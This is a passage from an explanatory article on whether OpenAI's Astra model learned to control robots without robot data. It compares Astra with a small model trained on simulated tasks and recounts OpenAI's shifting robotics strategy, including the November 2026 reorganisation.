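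They then trained the model on 40 simple simulated tasks, such as lifting and stacking. It first learned from its own successful attempts and then practised by reinforcement learning, with partial credit for approaching, grasping and lifting. The training used no real robot data and no answers from a stronger model. Afterwards, 85% of the model's movement requests were correct, and it succeeded in 96.7% of the real tasks, the same rate as Astra. It could also do things it had never practised, such as playing a checkmating move on a real chessboard. If 40 simple tasks are enough to teach a small model to control a robot this well, OpenAI would not have needed a large collection of robot data to teach Astra.

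Astra's pattern of strengths is some evidence against extensive robot training. A model that had practised a lot on robots should be better at common movements than at unusual instructions. MolmoAct 2 fits that description, since it put a Rubik's cube in a bowl every time but failed every time when asked to put it behind the bowl. Astra has nearly the opposite profile. It also works better when it specifies where the gripper should go than when it sets joint angles directly. That would make sense if it had learned about space mainly from sources such as 3D modelling, which OpenAI demonstrated at Astra's launch, but a little robot practice with gripper positions could have the same effect.

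Outside researchers can't determine whether a language model's ability to control robots depends on robot data without knowing what its training data contained. They can test the model on tasks it is unlikely to have seen. Berman and colleagues invented a pinball-like game for this reason, since older control problems are common in the text that models learn from. But a new task only rules out practice on that task. Testing whether robot data matter in general would require training the same model with and without them.

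Whether Astra had robot data matters more to the question of transfer than to the question of order. If it had none, then its broad training taught it to move objects, which would be a remarkable case of the shared structure that Maurer and colleagues describe. If it had some, it would have developed like the small model, which learned broadly from text and images and then learned motor skills with little further training. In both cases a generalist came first, and no one had to assemble robot specialists.

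### OpenAI's changing bets

OpenAI has changed its approach to building capable robots several times. It closed its first robotics team in 2020. Infobae, citing Fortune, reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba attributed the closure to scarce robot data and the existence of a more efficient route to AGI. The company began hiring for a new team in 2024, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Rebooting Its Robotics Team* (2024), which relays a Forbes report. It also worked with the humanoid robot maker Figure until February 2025, when Figure decided to develop its own AI.

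At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers expected robots to benefit most from models like Sora, its video generator, which has to represent how objects move. In November the company broke up its separate robotics team. The team's researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, and its applied and hardware teams moved to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's organisation. OpenAI told Fortune that general models such as Astra had proved directly useful for robots, and that the change would speed up its robotics work. It still plans to show its own humanoid robot in 2027.

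The reorganisation shows what OpenAI believed in November 2026, but it is weak evidence that the belief is correct, since the company had favoured video models only months earlier. OpenAI also had financial reasons to reorganise. Ryan notes in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees to drop "side quests" and that the company had cut back other projects, including Sora.

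Guanya Shi, an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, took the decision as a sign that OpenAI now sees robotics as one more use of general intelligence, like programming or legal work, rather than a special problem. But he still expects robots to carry small specialised models, because language models are slow and need a constant connection.

Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who co-founded Walden Robotics and is its chief executive, said that robotics companies, unlike the AI laboratories, already have robots at work in places such as factories. The experience and data from those robots help the companies adapt to each task. Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist, said it isn't clear that any current model will dominate robotics in the long run. Both men run companies that would lose business if a general model were enough. Tedrake's point is still strong,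 because Astra is weakest at precise physical work, and a factory can record thousands of examples of the exact movements it needs.
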